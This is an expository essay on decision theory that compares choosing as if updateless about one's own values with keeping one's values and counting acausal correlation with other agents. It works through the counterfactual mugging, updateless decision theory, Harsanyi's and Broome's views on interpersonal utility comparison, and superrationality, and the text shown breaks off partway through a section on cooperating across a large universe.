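# Being Updateless About One's Own Values, and Having Acausal Influence on Agents With Other Values

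## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of it asks which choice best serves the agent's own values, but some decision theorists think the agent should also give weight to values it does not hold. They argue for this in two ways. An agent might choose as if it did not yet know which values it would have, much as someone might cut a cake before knowing who gets which slice. Or it might keep its own values and treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do, so that if it gives weight to their values, it can expect them to be more likely to give weight to its own. It is not obvious whether these are two separate arguments or the same argument described in two ways.

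Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), raised the question in 2018 in a post asking which unaligned AIs, if any, would make good successors to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He based his case partly on the golden rule and partly on an odd scheme in which civilisations exchange worlds.

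Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory nine years earlier, replied in the comments with a distinction. An AI might be a good successor directly, because what it goes on to do with the universe is good by our own values. Or it might be a good successor indirectly. Its projects might be worth nothing to us, but our handing it control "causes" an AI with our values to receive control of some remote part of the universe. The quotation marks are Wei Dai's, and they are there because no signal passes between the two places. (Wei Dai also worried about double counting, if someone values aliens for their own sake and then adds a decision-theoretic reason to be nice to them.)

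Christiano accepted the division and leaned weakly towards caring more about the indirect kind, but he thought the line between the two was unclear. Part of the difficulty was deciding how far back to go behind the veil of ignorance, an imagined standpoint from which one chooses without knowing who one is or, in this case, what one values. Someone who goes back that far could describe this as being updateless about their values, or as having their own values and exerting acausal control on agents with other values. Christiano suspected that these "may end up being only semantic distinctions". He added that some of his ethical intuitions might belong to decision theory rather than to his values.

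The suspicion has some basis. Suppose an agent sets aside part of what it knows about itself and does what a more ignorant version of itself would have chosen. That version is in effect a different agent, and deferring to it looks a lot like keeping a bargain with it. But the two descriptions call for different calculations. An agent choosing behind the veil needs some way to add up the utility functions of several possible selves, while an agent that counts its choice as evidence needs to estimate how closely other agents' choices track its own. Calculations with such different inputs could still agree in every case, but it would be surprising if they did so by accident.

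### Utility, priors and policies

Here, an agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake. A utility function represents them by giving a number to each way the whole world might go, with higher numbers for worlds that are better by those values. It covers the whole world because an agent can care about things it will never see or touch.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking some evidence into account. To update on that evidence is to drop the possibilities it rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation, such as "umbrella if it is raining, no umbrella if it is dry". The expected utility of an act or a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

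Decision theorists disagree about how to work out the consequences of a choice. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, but people who take one box nearly always leave with the $1 million, and people who take both rarely do.

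Followers of causal decision theory judge a choice only by what it causes, so they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Followers of evidential decision theory take one box, because they judge a choice by how good the world would look if they learned they had made it.

### Exact copies and acausal influence

A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies shows the disagreement more clearly, since it needs no mysterious predictor. The same deterministic program runs in two separate rooms with identical inputs. Each copy cares only about its own money and must either keep $1 or send the other $3. The copies can't communicate.

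Let p be the probability that the other copy sends. A causal reasoner holds p fixed and compares an expected payoff of 1 + 3p dollars for keeping with 3p dollars for sending. Keeping is better by $1 whatever p is, so both copies keep and each ends up with $1. But p can't stay fixed while the choice varies, because two runs of the same program on the same input must logically give the same answer. The only possible outcomes are that both copies send and get $3 each, or both keep and get $1 each, so an evidential reasoner sends.

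People call this kind of connection acausal influence. One agent's choice bears on what another agent does because the two decide in similar ways, even though no cause links them. The word "influence" can mislead, since nothing travels between the rooms, and a defender of causal decision theory will insist that the choice only reveals what the other copy was going to do anyway. An evidential reasoner can accept all of that and still object to using the same p for both options, because the probability the agent assigns to the other copy's action should depend on which option the agent chooses.

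The reasoning in this example does not depend on the copies being perfect. If the copies wear different-colored hats, or their programs contain some noise, the link between their choices may weaken, but any remaining link is still relevant to the decision.

### The counterfactual mugging

In the copies' case, somebody is actually in the other room, and the $3 actually arrives. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case with no such person and no actual payoff. Omega, an imagined predictor that never errs and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will not meet Omega again. You knew nothing about the game until now, so you could not have committed yourself in advance.

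Paying now seems to waste $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so the payer cannot count on another self somewhere collecting the $10,000.

Treating choices as evidence is not enough to make an agent pay Omega the $100. An evidential reasoner who knows that the coin landed tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it keeps the money, even though it agrees that paying is evidence of what Omega would have done on heads. If asked before the toss, the same reasoner would have promised to pay. The exception is a reasoner that thinks it might be the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction. It is then unsure how the real coin landed, and it may pay after all. So an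 agent can be willing to cooperate with its copy without being willing to pay Omega, and vice versa.

A symmetric variant is sometimes offered as an argument for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Payers always gain $9,900, while refusers get nothing. This seems to show only that causal reasoners do badly. An evidential reasoner can pay without caring about the unrealised side of the coin, because its paying on heads is good evidence that it would have paid on tails, and it gets the $10,000 only if it would have. Nesov's original case, unlike this variant, isolates the question of whether to care about the unrealised side.

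### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should choose from the standpoint it had before the toss. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) formulates it for an AI whose decision procedure is a program S. S takes all of the AI's memories and sensory data as one input, X, and outputs a decision. The universe is also a program, or a list of candidate programs, each of which may run S. To evaluate an output, the AI works out how all those programs would go if S returned that output on X. It counts the consequences wherever a program runs S or anything logically equivalent to S, such as in Omega's prediction or in a copy in another room. The AI then picks the output with the best overall result by its utility function.

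The AI never discards the worlds that its observations have excluded. Wei Dai's first worked example is the counterfactual mugging. The heads and tails worlds each keep a weight of one half, and the AI pays as long as paying makes it sufficiently more likely that Omega predicts payment.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white, and predicts the colour of each one. The best rule is to report the share of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the AI gives a probability of 4/9 that the next is red, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The policy takes the observations as inputs, but they do not change which worlds the AI uses to judge the policy.

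McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formal statement of the theory. Let f be a policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Let E be a full history of how the candidate worlds run, M(f, E) the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) its utility. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summing over all histories E.

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU before it looks at any input. When the input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

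Scoring whole policies fixed a flaw in Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, which scored single outputs. Suppose someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks each output separately, and happens to expect that it would have chosen $10 for the other result, will choose $10 for this one too. An agent that picks a whole policy will choose $20 whichever way the coin lands.

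The formula uses the same U for every history and every input. AlephNeil (2010) spells out this restriction in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describing UDT as a method for one player, who treats any other players as robots whose behaviour it must predict. On this account, UDT has little to offer about games between several players who each have a utility function. Being updateless about values therefore extends the original theory, in which the agent ignores what it has learned about which world it is in but still acts on its knowledge of what it wants.

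Whether paying Omega is the better policy also depends on the prior more than the story suggests. One reader, commenting under *Counterfactual Mugging*, invented a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. Judged from before the evidence, the best policy is whichever one the prior makes more profitable, which need not be the generous one, and the theory does not supply the prior. Christiano's worry about how far back to go is partly about which prior to use.

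*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) notes that acting updatelessly means, by definition, doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad from one's current perspective. In the mugging, the payer can at least say that it would have liked to have the $10,000, but an agent that sets its own values aside may have no such benefit to point to.

### Three agents to compare

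With these ideas, we can distinguish three agents that people tend to conflate when they talk about "giving weight to other values."

| Agent | Probabilities it uses | Values it scores with | When Omega asks for $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updating agent | Everything it knows now | Its own | Refuses |
| Agent updateless about facts | A prior from before some of the evidence | Its own | Pays |
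| Agent updateless about values | A prior from before it knew its values | Several utility functions, each with a weight | Pays |

The updating agent in this comparison is an evidential reasoner, so it sends the $3 to its copy. It is the clearest example of an agent that has its own values and influences others acausally. An agent that is updateless about facts can have the same influence, but it also gives weight to possibilities it knows did not happen.

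The mugging does not distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because the agent wants money whichever way the coin lands. To tell them apart, suppose the coin determines what the agent values. It landed tails, so the agent loves gardens. On heads, the agent would have loved music. Omega asks the agent to give up one garden, and says that on heads Omega would have put on a hundred concerts for the music lover, provided the garden lover would give up the garden on tails. The agent that is updateless about facts evaluates the choice from before the toss, but still by its current love of gardens. It gives the hundred concerts no value, so it declines. The agent that is updateless about values evaluates the heads world partly by the music lover's utility function, and gives up the garden if that function has enough weight in the sum. The weights on the two functions are the value weights.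 It is hard to say where they should come from, because nothing in the two utility functions fixes how many concerts equal a garden.

This agent differs from one that does not know what it values, though the two are easy to confuse. In the discussion under Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), one participant distinguishes them using an even mix of rainbows and puppies. If the mix best describes someone's actual preferences, the participant agrees that this person should maximise rainbows. (Adding two utility functions can easily produce this lopsided result, because every resource goes wherever it raises the total most.) If the mix describes someone's credences about true values that they have not yet worked out, the participant considers the situation different.

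An agent that is unsure whether it values rainbows or puppies should be willing to give something up for a reliable answer, and if the answer is "puppies", it has no further reason to make rainbows. An agent that is updateless about its values already knows that it wants puppies, so more information about its values would not change what it does. Its policy includes an instruction for that case, which may be to make rainbows.

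### The gift case

The counterfactual mugging involves a self who never existed, and the copies' dilemma involves two agents who differ only in who they want to get the money. Christiano asked about agents that exist and want different things. In the simplest such case, two agents, A and B, never interact and cannot find out what the other did. Each has one unit of resources. A can turn its unit into 1 unit of the good that A values or 3 units of the good that B values. B can turn its unit into 1 unit of the good that B values or 3 units of the good that A values. Perhaps each lives where the other's good is easier to make. Both agents know all this.

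Each agent cares about its own good wherever it exists. A values a unit of its good that B makes at the far end of the universe as much as one it makes itself. The case depends on this assumption, because without it A would not value a unit that it could never receive or even observe.

Each cell below gives the total amount of A's good, followed by the total amount of B's good.

| | B keeps | B gives |
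| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A gives | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets one more unit of its own good by keeping, and the same goes for B. Yet each gets 3 units if both give and only 1 if both keep. The two numbers in a cell are on separate scales, so adding them requires value weights. Without those weights, we can't say that 3, 3 is "six units of value" or that a unit of A's good matters as much as a unit of B's.

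The table also leaves out how similarly the two agents reason. The copies were certain to choose alike because they were the same program. A and B want different things, which could affect how they decide. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group that has written about this sort of cooperation, assumes that an agent's values do not strongly constrain how it finds decisions. If that is right, some agents with other values will reason about the same problem in the same way and reach the same conclusion, so an agent that defects should expect its close counterparts to defect too. If values do shape reasoning, A may learn little about B's choice from its own.

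## How to choose as if one did not know one's values

A can decide what to do with its unit without estimating how similarly B reasons. It can ask what it would choose if it did not know whether it had A's values or B's. Working that out takes five steps:

1. List the values the agent might have had.
2. Give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Put the utility functions on a common scale, so that it makes sense to add them.
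4. Choose the policy with the highest weighted total. The policy takes both the agent's evidence and the agent's values as inputs, and returns an action for each combination.
5. Look up the agent's actual evidence and actual values in the policy, and take the action it returns.

In symbols, the agent chooses the policy f that maximises

W(f) = w₁ · EU₁(f) + w₂ · EU₂(f) + … + wₙ · EUₙ(f)

where EU₁(f) is the expected utility of f by the first utility function on the list, using probabilities from before the agent knew its values, and w₁ is that function's weight. This is the UDT formula with several utility functions where the original has one.

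### The gift case with equal weights

The simplest way to run the procedure on the gift case is to list A's values and B's values, weight each at 1/2, and count one unit of A's good as equal to one unit of B's. If A gives, it makes 3 units of B's good, which add 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to the total. If A keeps, it makes 1 unit of its own good, which adds 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Giving adds more to the total, so A gives.

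B's action doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds the same amount to the total whether A gives or keeps. A therefore gives even if it is certain that B will keep. The same calculation applies to B.

| Policy | A's good | B's good | Total with equal weights | Total with 4/5 on A's values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A gives, B keeps | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
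| A keeps, B gives | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both give | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows what happens when A's values get more weight. If w is the weight on A's values, A adds w to the total by keeping its unit and 3 × (1 − w) by giving it. Keeping is better when w is greater than 3 × (1 − w), or above 3/4. Even if A can split its unit, it gives all of it when w is 0.74 and none when w is 0.76.

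That column also assumes that both agents use the same weights, so B gives its unit to A and gets nothing back. If each agent instead put 4/5 of the weight on its own values, both would keep their units and each would end up with 1. The same happens whenever each agent gives its own values enough weight, even though both would like to avoid that outcome.

In the fifth step, A looks at its actual values, finds that it cares only about its own good, and gives anyway. A gets nothing it wants from this unless B gives too.

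### Which values to list, and how much weight to give them

Both agents exist in the gift case, so both utility functions can score the same world, and the natural choice is to list only those two. A could also list the values of every other agent in the universe, or values that nobody actually holds but that A would have had if its history had gone differently.

A's choice also depends on whether the list contains agents or value systems. Suppose that four agents out of five share A's values and the fifth shares B's. If A gives every agent an equal weight, its own values get 4/5, so it keeps. If it gives every distinct value system an equal weight, its own values get 1/2, so it gives.

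In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi argued for counting people equally by imagining an impartial observer who ranks social arrangements without knowing which member of society they will be. The observer has an equal chance of being each member. Harsanyi showed that if the observer follows the usual axioms of expected utility, and accepts each person's preferences when imagining being that person, they will rank arrangements by the average of everyone's utility. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates". That seems a bit generous, since giving the observer an equal chance of being anyone is itself an ethical assumption. An observer with a 90% chance of being one particular person could follow the same axioms and reach a different ranking.

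Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, compare Harsanyi's problem with that of an agent who knows who it is but is unsure which of several value functions is correct. One natural rule, which uses a sum similar to Harsanyi's, is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted value. This is formally very close to not knowing one's identity, but the weights have different sources. Fairness might require equal chances of being each person, whereas nothing requires someone torn between two moral theories to find them equally likely.

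An agent that already knows its values has no such credences to use. It could weight each set of values equally, on grounds of fairness, or by the probability that an agent like itself would end up with it. If nine in ten of the agents produced by the process that made A care about A's good, the probability approach gives A's values a weight of 0.9, and A keeps. The probability depends on how early a standpoint the agent takes, which the veil procedure does not specify.

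### Finding a common scale

Harsanyi thought that people compare each other's utilities all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which you would probably give to the friend who would enjoy it most. He distinguished comparisons of levels (is Ann better off than Bob?) from comparisons of differences (would Ann gain more from the ticket than Bob would?). Adding utilities requires only comparisons of differences, because shifting someone's zero point changes every total by the same amount. So in the gift case, A has to know how 3 more units of B's good compare with 1 fewer unit of its own, but not whether having none of A's good is worse by A's values than having none of B's good is by B's.

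For a single agent, gambles can reveal differences in utility. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. If you like bananas most and coconuts least, we can assign bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts a utility of 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which you are indifferent between the strawberry and a gamble that gives you a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If you would trade the strawberry for a gamble with only a slim chance of a banana, the strawberry's utility must be close to the coconut's.

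The method works for Ann and Bob separately, but it does not connect their scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so one can build any weights into the scales. This makes "equal weights" less informative than it sounds. If one unit of B's good counts for as much as three units of A's, then equal weights have the same effect as weights of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B with equal units. In the gift case, A gives under equal weights as long as one unit of B's good counts for more than a third of a unit of A's. That margin is fairly wide, but someone still has to judge whether the true figure falls within it.

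One could try to derive the common scale from the agents' preferences, for example by setting each agent's best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. Both agents in the gift case can end up with anything from 0 to 4 units, so a unit would count for 1/4 for each agent and the earlier answer would stand. But suppose A's good could also appear elsewhere, up to 400 units in total. A unit of A's good now counts for only 1/400, and A should give its unit away even if its own values have a weight of 0.99. It seems odd that a possibility that A's choice does not affect should make so much difference.

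*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes another method, which numbers each person's outcomes from worst to best and compares the numbers. In the gift case, each agent ranks the four outcomes, so getting 0, 1, 3 or 4 units puts it at position 1, 2, 3 or 4. When A gives, it drops one position and B rises two, whatever B does. The exchange rate is then 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, so A stops giving once the weight on its own values is above 2/3. An agent with a weight of 0.7 on its own values would give if it counted units and keep if it counted positions.

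Greaves and Lederman also mention that there may be basic facts about how strongly different people want things, which no ranking of outcomes captures. If so, a right scale exists, and the problem is finding it. Harsanyi was optimistic about doing this for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life, but less optimistic when a group of people say they greatly enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art that you don't enjoy. Agents whose values have little in common with ours would presumably be more like the art lovers than like friends who might want a concert ticket.

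### Would everyone behind the veil agree?

Harsanyi's observer has to compare situations such as "living in a house with a garden, with a gardener's tastes" and "living next to a concert hall, with a musician's tastes". Economists call preferences between such situations extended preferences. If everyone behind the veil had the same extended preferences, these would supply a single scale, and it would not matter who was choosing.

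Harsanyi thought that we do have the same ones, at bottom. He wrote the utility that person i gets from resources Aᵢ as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a list of everything about the person that explains their tastes, including their genes, education and life experience. The function V stands for the psychological laws that lead from these causes to a utility function. Since Rᵢ already contains every difference between people, V itself must be, as Harsanyi puts it, "the same for all individuals". We know V only roughly, so we will often make mistakes when we compare people, but on this view there is something to be mistaken about.

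Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that as you get older you care more about comfort and less about excitement. At age t, your utility from an amount c of comfort and an amount e of excitement is

U₁ = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e

Multiplying this by 100/t gives another function that represents exactly the same preferences at every age:

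U₂ = log c + (100/t − 1) · log e

For a life with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, using base-10 logarithms, U₁ rises from 1.2 to 1.5 between the ages of 20 and 50, while U₂ falls from 6 to 3. Neither change shows whether you would like to be older or younger, because age is a cause of your preferences here, not one of the things you are ranking. If the rise in U₁ showed that you would like to be older, the fall in U₂ would show the opposite.

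Harsanyi's V has the same defect. It is a universal law that explains why people want different things, not a universal preference. It gives one preference ordering for each set of causes R, but no information about how to compare one person's ordering with another's.

Broome gives himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he would not value knowledge in the same way as a financial adviser, but he values it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. The two would still disagree if the descriptions of the two lives included the causes of each person's tastes.

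Broome finds a second argument mixed up with this one, and it is harder to dismiss. If I took on all your characteristics, none of my own personality would remain. Your life would therefore be exactly as good for me as it is for you, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all rank these imagined lives the same way. Broome rejects only the premise that people prefer whatever would be better for them. He thinks that lives contain several kinds of good, and that no objective scale fixes how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Two people can then weigh the goods differently without either being irrational or badly informed.

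Greaves and Lederman defend the idea that people have extended preferences, but they agree with Broome that these preferences differ from person to person. They show that the differences cause trouble for attempts to build comparisons of well-being out of preferences. Suppose that Olga and Neil would each rather live their own life in world 1 than in world 2, and that everyone would rather be Olga in world 2 than Neil in world 1, and Neil in world 2 than Olga in world 1. Each person's preferences are consistent. But if we respect both people's preferences about their own lives and the preferences that everyone shares, we get a circle. Olga in world 1 is better off than Olga in world 2, who is better off than Neil in world 1, who is better off than Neil in world 2, who is better off than Olga in world 1.

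A defender of extended preferences could avoid this problem by letting the overall ranking override what people want for their own lives. But that gives up the idea that people are better off when they get what they prefer, which was the reason for starting from preferences. Alternatively, the defender could hold that fully informed, rational people always prefer the better of two lives. If such people still disagree widely, most pairs of lives become incomparable, since one dissenter is enough to block a comparison. If they all agree, they do so because they know which lives are better and adjust their preferences to match. That explanation is circular, because on this theory the preferences determine which lives are better.

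The defender also needs a rule for combining different people's extended preferences into one ranking. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find that such a rule runs into a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The scales in the gift case that used best and worst outcomes, or positions in a ranking, also violate this condition, which is why irrelevant-looking possibilities could change the answer.

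All of this work concerns well-being, whereas A's values concern whole worlds. This difference removes some of the puzzles, because nobody behind the veil has to imagine living as B. But the chooser still has to say how many units of B's good make up for losing one unit of A's, and Broome's objection still applies to that judgment. A chooser who cares about gardens and one who cares about music can understand both utility functions perfectly and still give different answers.

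### Risk behind the veil

Even with weights and a common scale, the fourth step requires another choice. Dietrich and Jabarian show that "maximise expected value" can mean several things when the values themselves are uncertain. In their example, an agent has two equally credible value functions, both averse to risk. Each values a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes worth 4 and 0 at only 1, although the average is 2.

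The agent compares two options. Option 1 leads to a known outcome worth 4 under one value function and 0 under the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 under both and an outcome worth 0 under both. The table adds a third option, a certain outcome worth 1.5 under both.

| How the agent takes the expected value | Option 1 | Option 2 | Certain 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After all uncertainty resolves ("ex-post") | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
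| Before any uncertainty resolves ("ex-ante") | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After learning the right values, before learning the facts | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After learning the facts, before learning the right values | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

An ex-post agent averages the value it would get across every way the facts and its values could turn out. It doesn't penalise risk, so it prefers either gamble to the certain 1.5. An ex-ante agent treats both kinds of uncertainty as one gamble and uses its risk-averse value functions to evaluate a gamble of that shape, so it takes the certain 1.5. Of the other two rules, one penalises only risk about the facts and the other only risk about values, so they disagree about which of the two original options is better.

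Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all these ways of taking the expected value agree if and only if the agent is certain that a gamble is worth exactly the average value of its outcomes. The simple arithmetic for the gift case relied on this unstated assumption, and dropping it can change the choice. Suppose B keeps. If A also keeps, the result is worth 1 by either agent's values. If A gives, the result is worth 0 by A's values and 4 by B's. To a chooser who might be either agent, A's giving is therefore a fifty-fifty gamble between 4 and 0. An ex-post chooser values this gamble at 2 and tells A to give. An ex-ante chooser with the risk-averse value functions above values it at 1 and is indifferent, and a slightly more risk-averse one would tell A to keep.

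The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), wanted choosers to be much more cautious than that and make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. If we apply maximin to the units in the gift case, the best policy for the pair is still for both to give, because then the worse-off side gets 3. But when B's choice is fixed, A should do whatever B does. If B keeps, keeping leaves both sides with 1, while giving would leave A's values with 0. If B gives, giving leaves both sides with 3, while keeping would leave B's values with 0.

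So A gives "whatever the other does" only if the chooser behind the veil doesn't mind risk much. A cautious chooser needs a view about what B will do, which the veil alone doesn't provide. Maximin also requires a different kind of comparison between A and B, as Harsanyi notes, because the chooser has to compare their levels of utility to know who is worse off.

### What the chooser wants

A chooser behind a veil of ignorance has to want something, or it would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. In Rawls's version, the parties don't know their particular aims, but they want what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any aim. So they can choose sensibly without knowing whether they will turn out to be gardeners or musicians.

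This does not help much in the gift case. Each agent has one unit of resources whichever policy the chooser picks. A party that cares only about the distribution of resources has no reason to prefer giving over keeping, because the difference between 1 unit and 3 appears only when we consider what the agents want to make with their resources.

Another idea is to imagine a chooser with amnesia. Greaves and Lederman discuss a proposal by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in which someone has forgotten nearly everything about herself and we ask which of two facts she would prefer to learn about who she is. They observe that such a person must have preferences but may not know what they are. Ignorance of one's values therefore may not produce impartiality. If A forgot that it loves gardens but went on loving them, it might still be drawn to policies that produce more gardens. Taking away an agent's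 knowledge of its values does not stop them from affecting its choice, so the value weights have to come from somewhere else.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo ran into the same difficulty in decision theory, starting from a version of UDT known as UDT2. In UDT2, an agent in a state of knowledge Y goes back to an earlier state X, spends a little time looking for the policy P that best serves its utility function U given what it knew in X, and then does P(Y). Ngo found it suspicious that the earlier agent has the later agent's utility function, even though it knows less and has less time to think. If you go back so far that you don't know who or where you are, it is unclear how you could know what you care about.

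Ngo considered withholding the utility function from the earlier agent and letting it choose a policy P(Y, U), which takes the values as an input, as in the five steps above. But the earlier agent would then have to add up the utilities of different agents, and Ngo saw no canonical way to do that. Ngo therefore suggested that the earlier agent choose the policy P together with a value-learning algorithm V, which would turn any state of knowledge into a utility function and put all those functions on a comparable scale. The agent would look for the pair that made P(Y) score as well as possible according to V(Y), over all the states of knowledge Y it might end up in.

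Ngo withdrew this version in an edit, saying only that it doesn't work. The problem is probably that the agent chooses both the policy and the standard for judging it. It could pick a V that gives every world the highest possible utility, pair it with a policy of doing nothing, and get a perfect score.

Ngo's replacement has the agent go back to an earlier state of knowledge and an earlier set of preferences, U′, which includes preferences about how its values should change over time. The earlier agent then chooses P and V together to do as well as possible by U′, so it can no longer score well just by choosing values that are easy to satisfy. Ngo admitted that it seems a bit wacky for an earlier self to tell you to change your utility function, but doubted that this was any weirder than its telling you to change your policy, since you got your values from some process or other.

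One participant in the discussion doubted that any of this was new. An agent could treat its utility as one more thing it observes, like a number in the corner of its eye, and ordinary UDT could maximise that number. Ngo replied that nobody observes such a number, so something like V has to work out values from experience. The participant accepted this, but thought that once someone had chosen V, its outputs were just more observations. The participant's bigger worry was that this is a poor picture of how real agents come to value things. It treats dogs and apples as mere means to a high score, and it lets worlds in which the agent would have cared about something easy to make lay claim to its resources. (Ngo was willing to accept some such claims, including one between a paperclip maximiser and a lollipop maximiser.)

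Another participant defended the older view that a UDT agent has one unchanging preference. On this view, going back to an earlier state preserves the preferences the agent had then, and if its current utility function differs from them, that function is mistaken.

Ngo's final version gives the chooser preferences to act on, but it makes the result depend heavily on the agent's history. Suppose A once did not particularly value either good and wanted its later self to get whatever it came to value, with no preference about which values those would be. Then U′ might support something like equal weights, and A would give. If U′ already favored A's good, A would keep. If A has always had its present values, it has no earlier preferences to go back to, and the proposal gives it no reason to count B's values at all.

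## How to keep one's values and count what similar agents will do

A can also leave its values exactly as they are and ask what its choice tells it about B. If giving is good enough evidence that B will give too, A should give for the sake of its own good. An agent that reasons this way goes through these steps:

1. Identify the other agents who make decisions in a similar way.
2. Estimate the correlation strength, d, between its choice and theirs.
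3. Find out what it could do for their values and what they could do for its own.
4. Settle what counts as a fair return, since everyone has to arrive at the same terms without talking.
5. Give if doing so raises its own expected utility.

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, defines d as a difference between two probabilities (EDT is short for evidential decision theory). From A's side, it is

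d = P(B gives | A gives) − P(B gives | A keeps)

A assigns both probabilities. The value of d is 1 for an exact copy of A and 0 for an agent whose choice has nothing to do with A's.

In the gift case, A expects 1 + 3 × P(B gives | A keeps) units of its good if it keeps, and 3 × P(B gives | A gives) units if it gives. If d is the difference between those two probabilities, A loses 1 unit by giving and expects to gain 3d, so it gives only if d is above 1/3. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses the same numbers for two players who can each pay $1 to send the other $3. If each thinks that paying makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to pay, each expects to gain 50% × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying.

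It is easy to mistake d for the chance that B gives. Suppose A thinks that B is 90% likely to give if A gives, and 60% likely if A keeps. B will probably be generous, but d is only 0.3, so A expects 2.7 units from giving and 2.8 from keeping. Now suppose the two chances are 40% and 0%. B will probably keep whatever A does, and yet A should give, because it expects 1.2 units from giving and 1 from keeping. (Behind the veil with equal weights, A gave without asking about any of this.)

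More generally, if an agent loses c by giving and gains b from the other agent's gift, it should give when d is above c/b.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983, using "super" to mean inclusive, as in "superorganism". *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) retells his thought experiment with simple payoffs. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply with C, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or D, which adds $5 to their own. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each person gets $5 if everyone replies D and $38 if everyone replies C. D earns a person more whatever the others do, but Hofstadter also tells them in the letter that he chose them because they think alike about problems like this one.

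A player who replies C gives up $5 and makes each of 19 $2 gifts more likely. If d is the same for all the other players, C is better when 38d is more than 5, which means d is above about 0.13. With 200 players, a d of 0.013 would be enough, which shows that many weak correlations can have the same effect as one strong one.

In the version closer to Hofstadter's own, the players read in the letter that they are all highly rational, with no mention of similarity. A player can then reason that whatever is rational for one of them is rational for all. That argument works only if the problem has a single rational answer, whereas similar players could all reply C even if it did not.

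### Cooperating across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality has few implications for how people on Earth treat each other, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. This changes if the universe contains vast numbers of agents we will never observe. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give three possibilities, any one of which would be enough to make this true: space may continue far beyond what we can see, perhaps forever; the process that started our universe may have produced many others; or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be correct.

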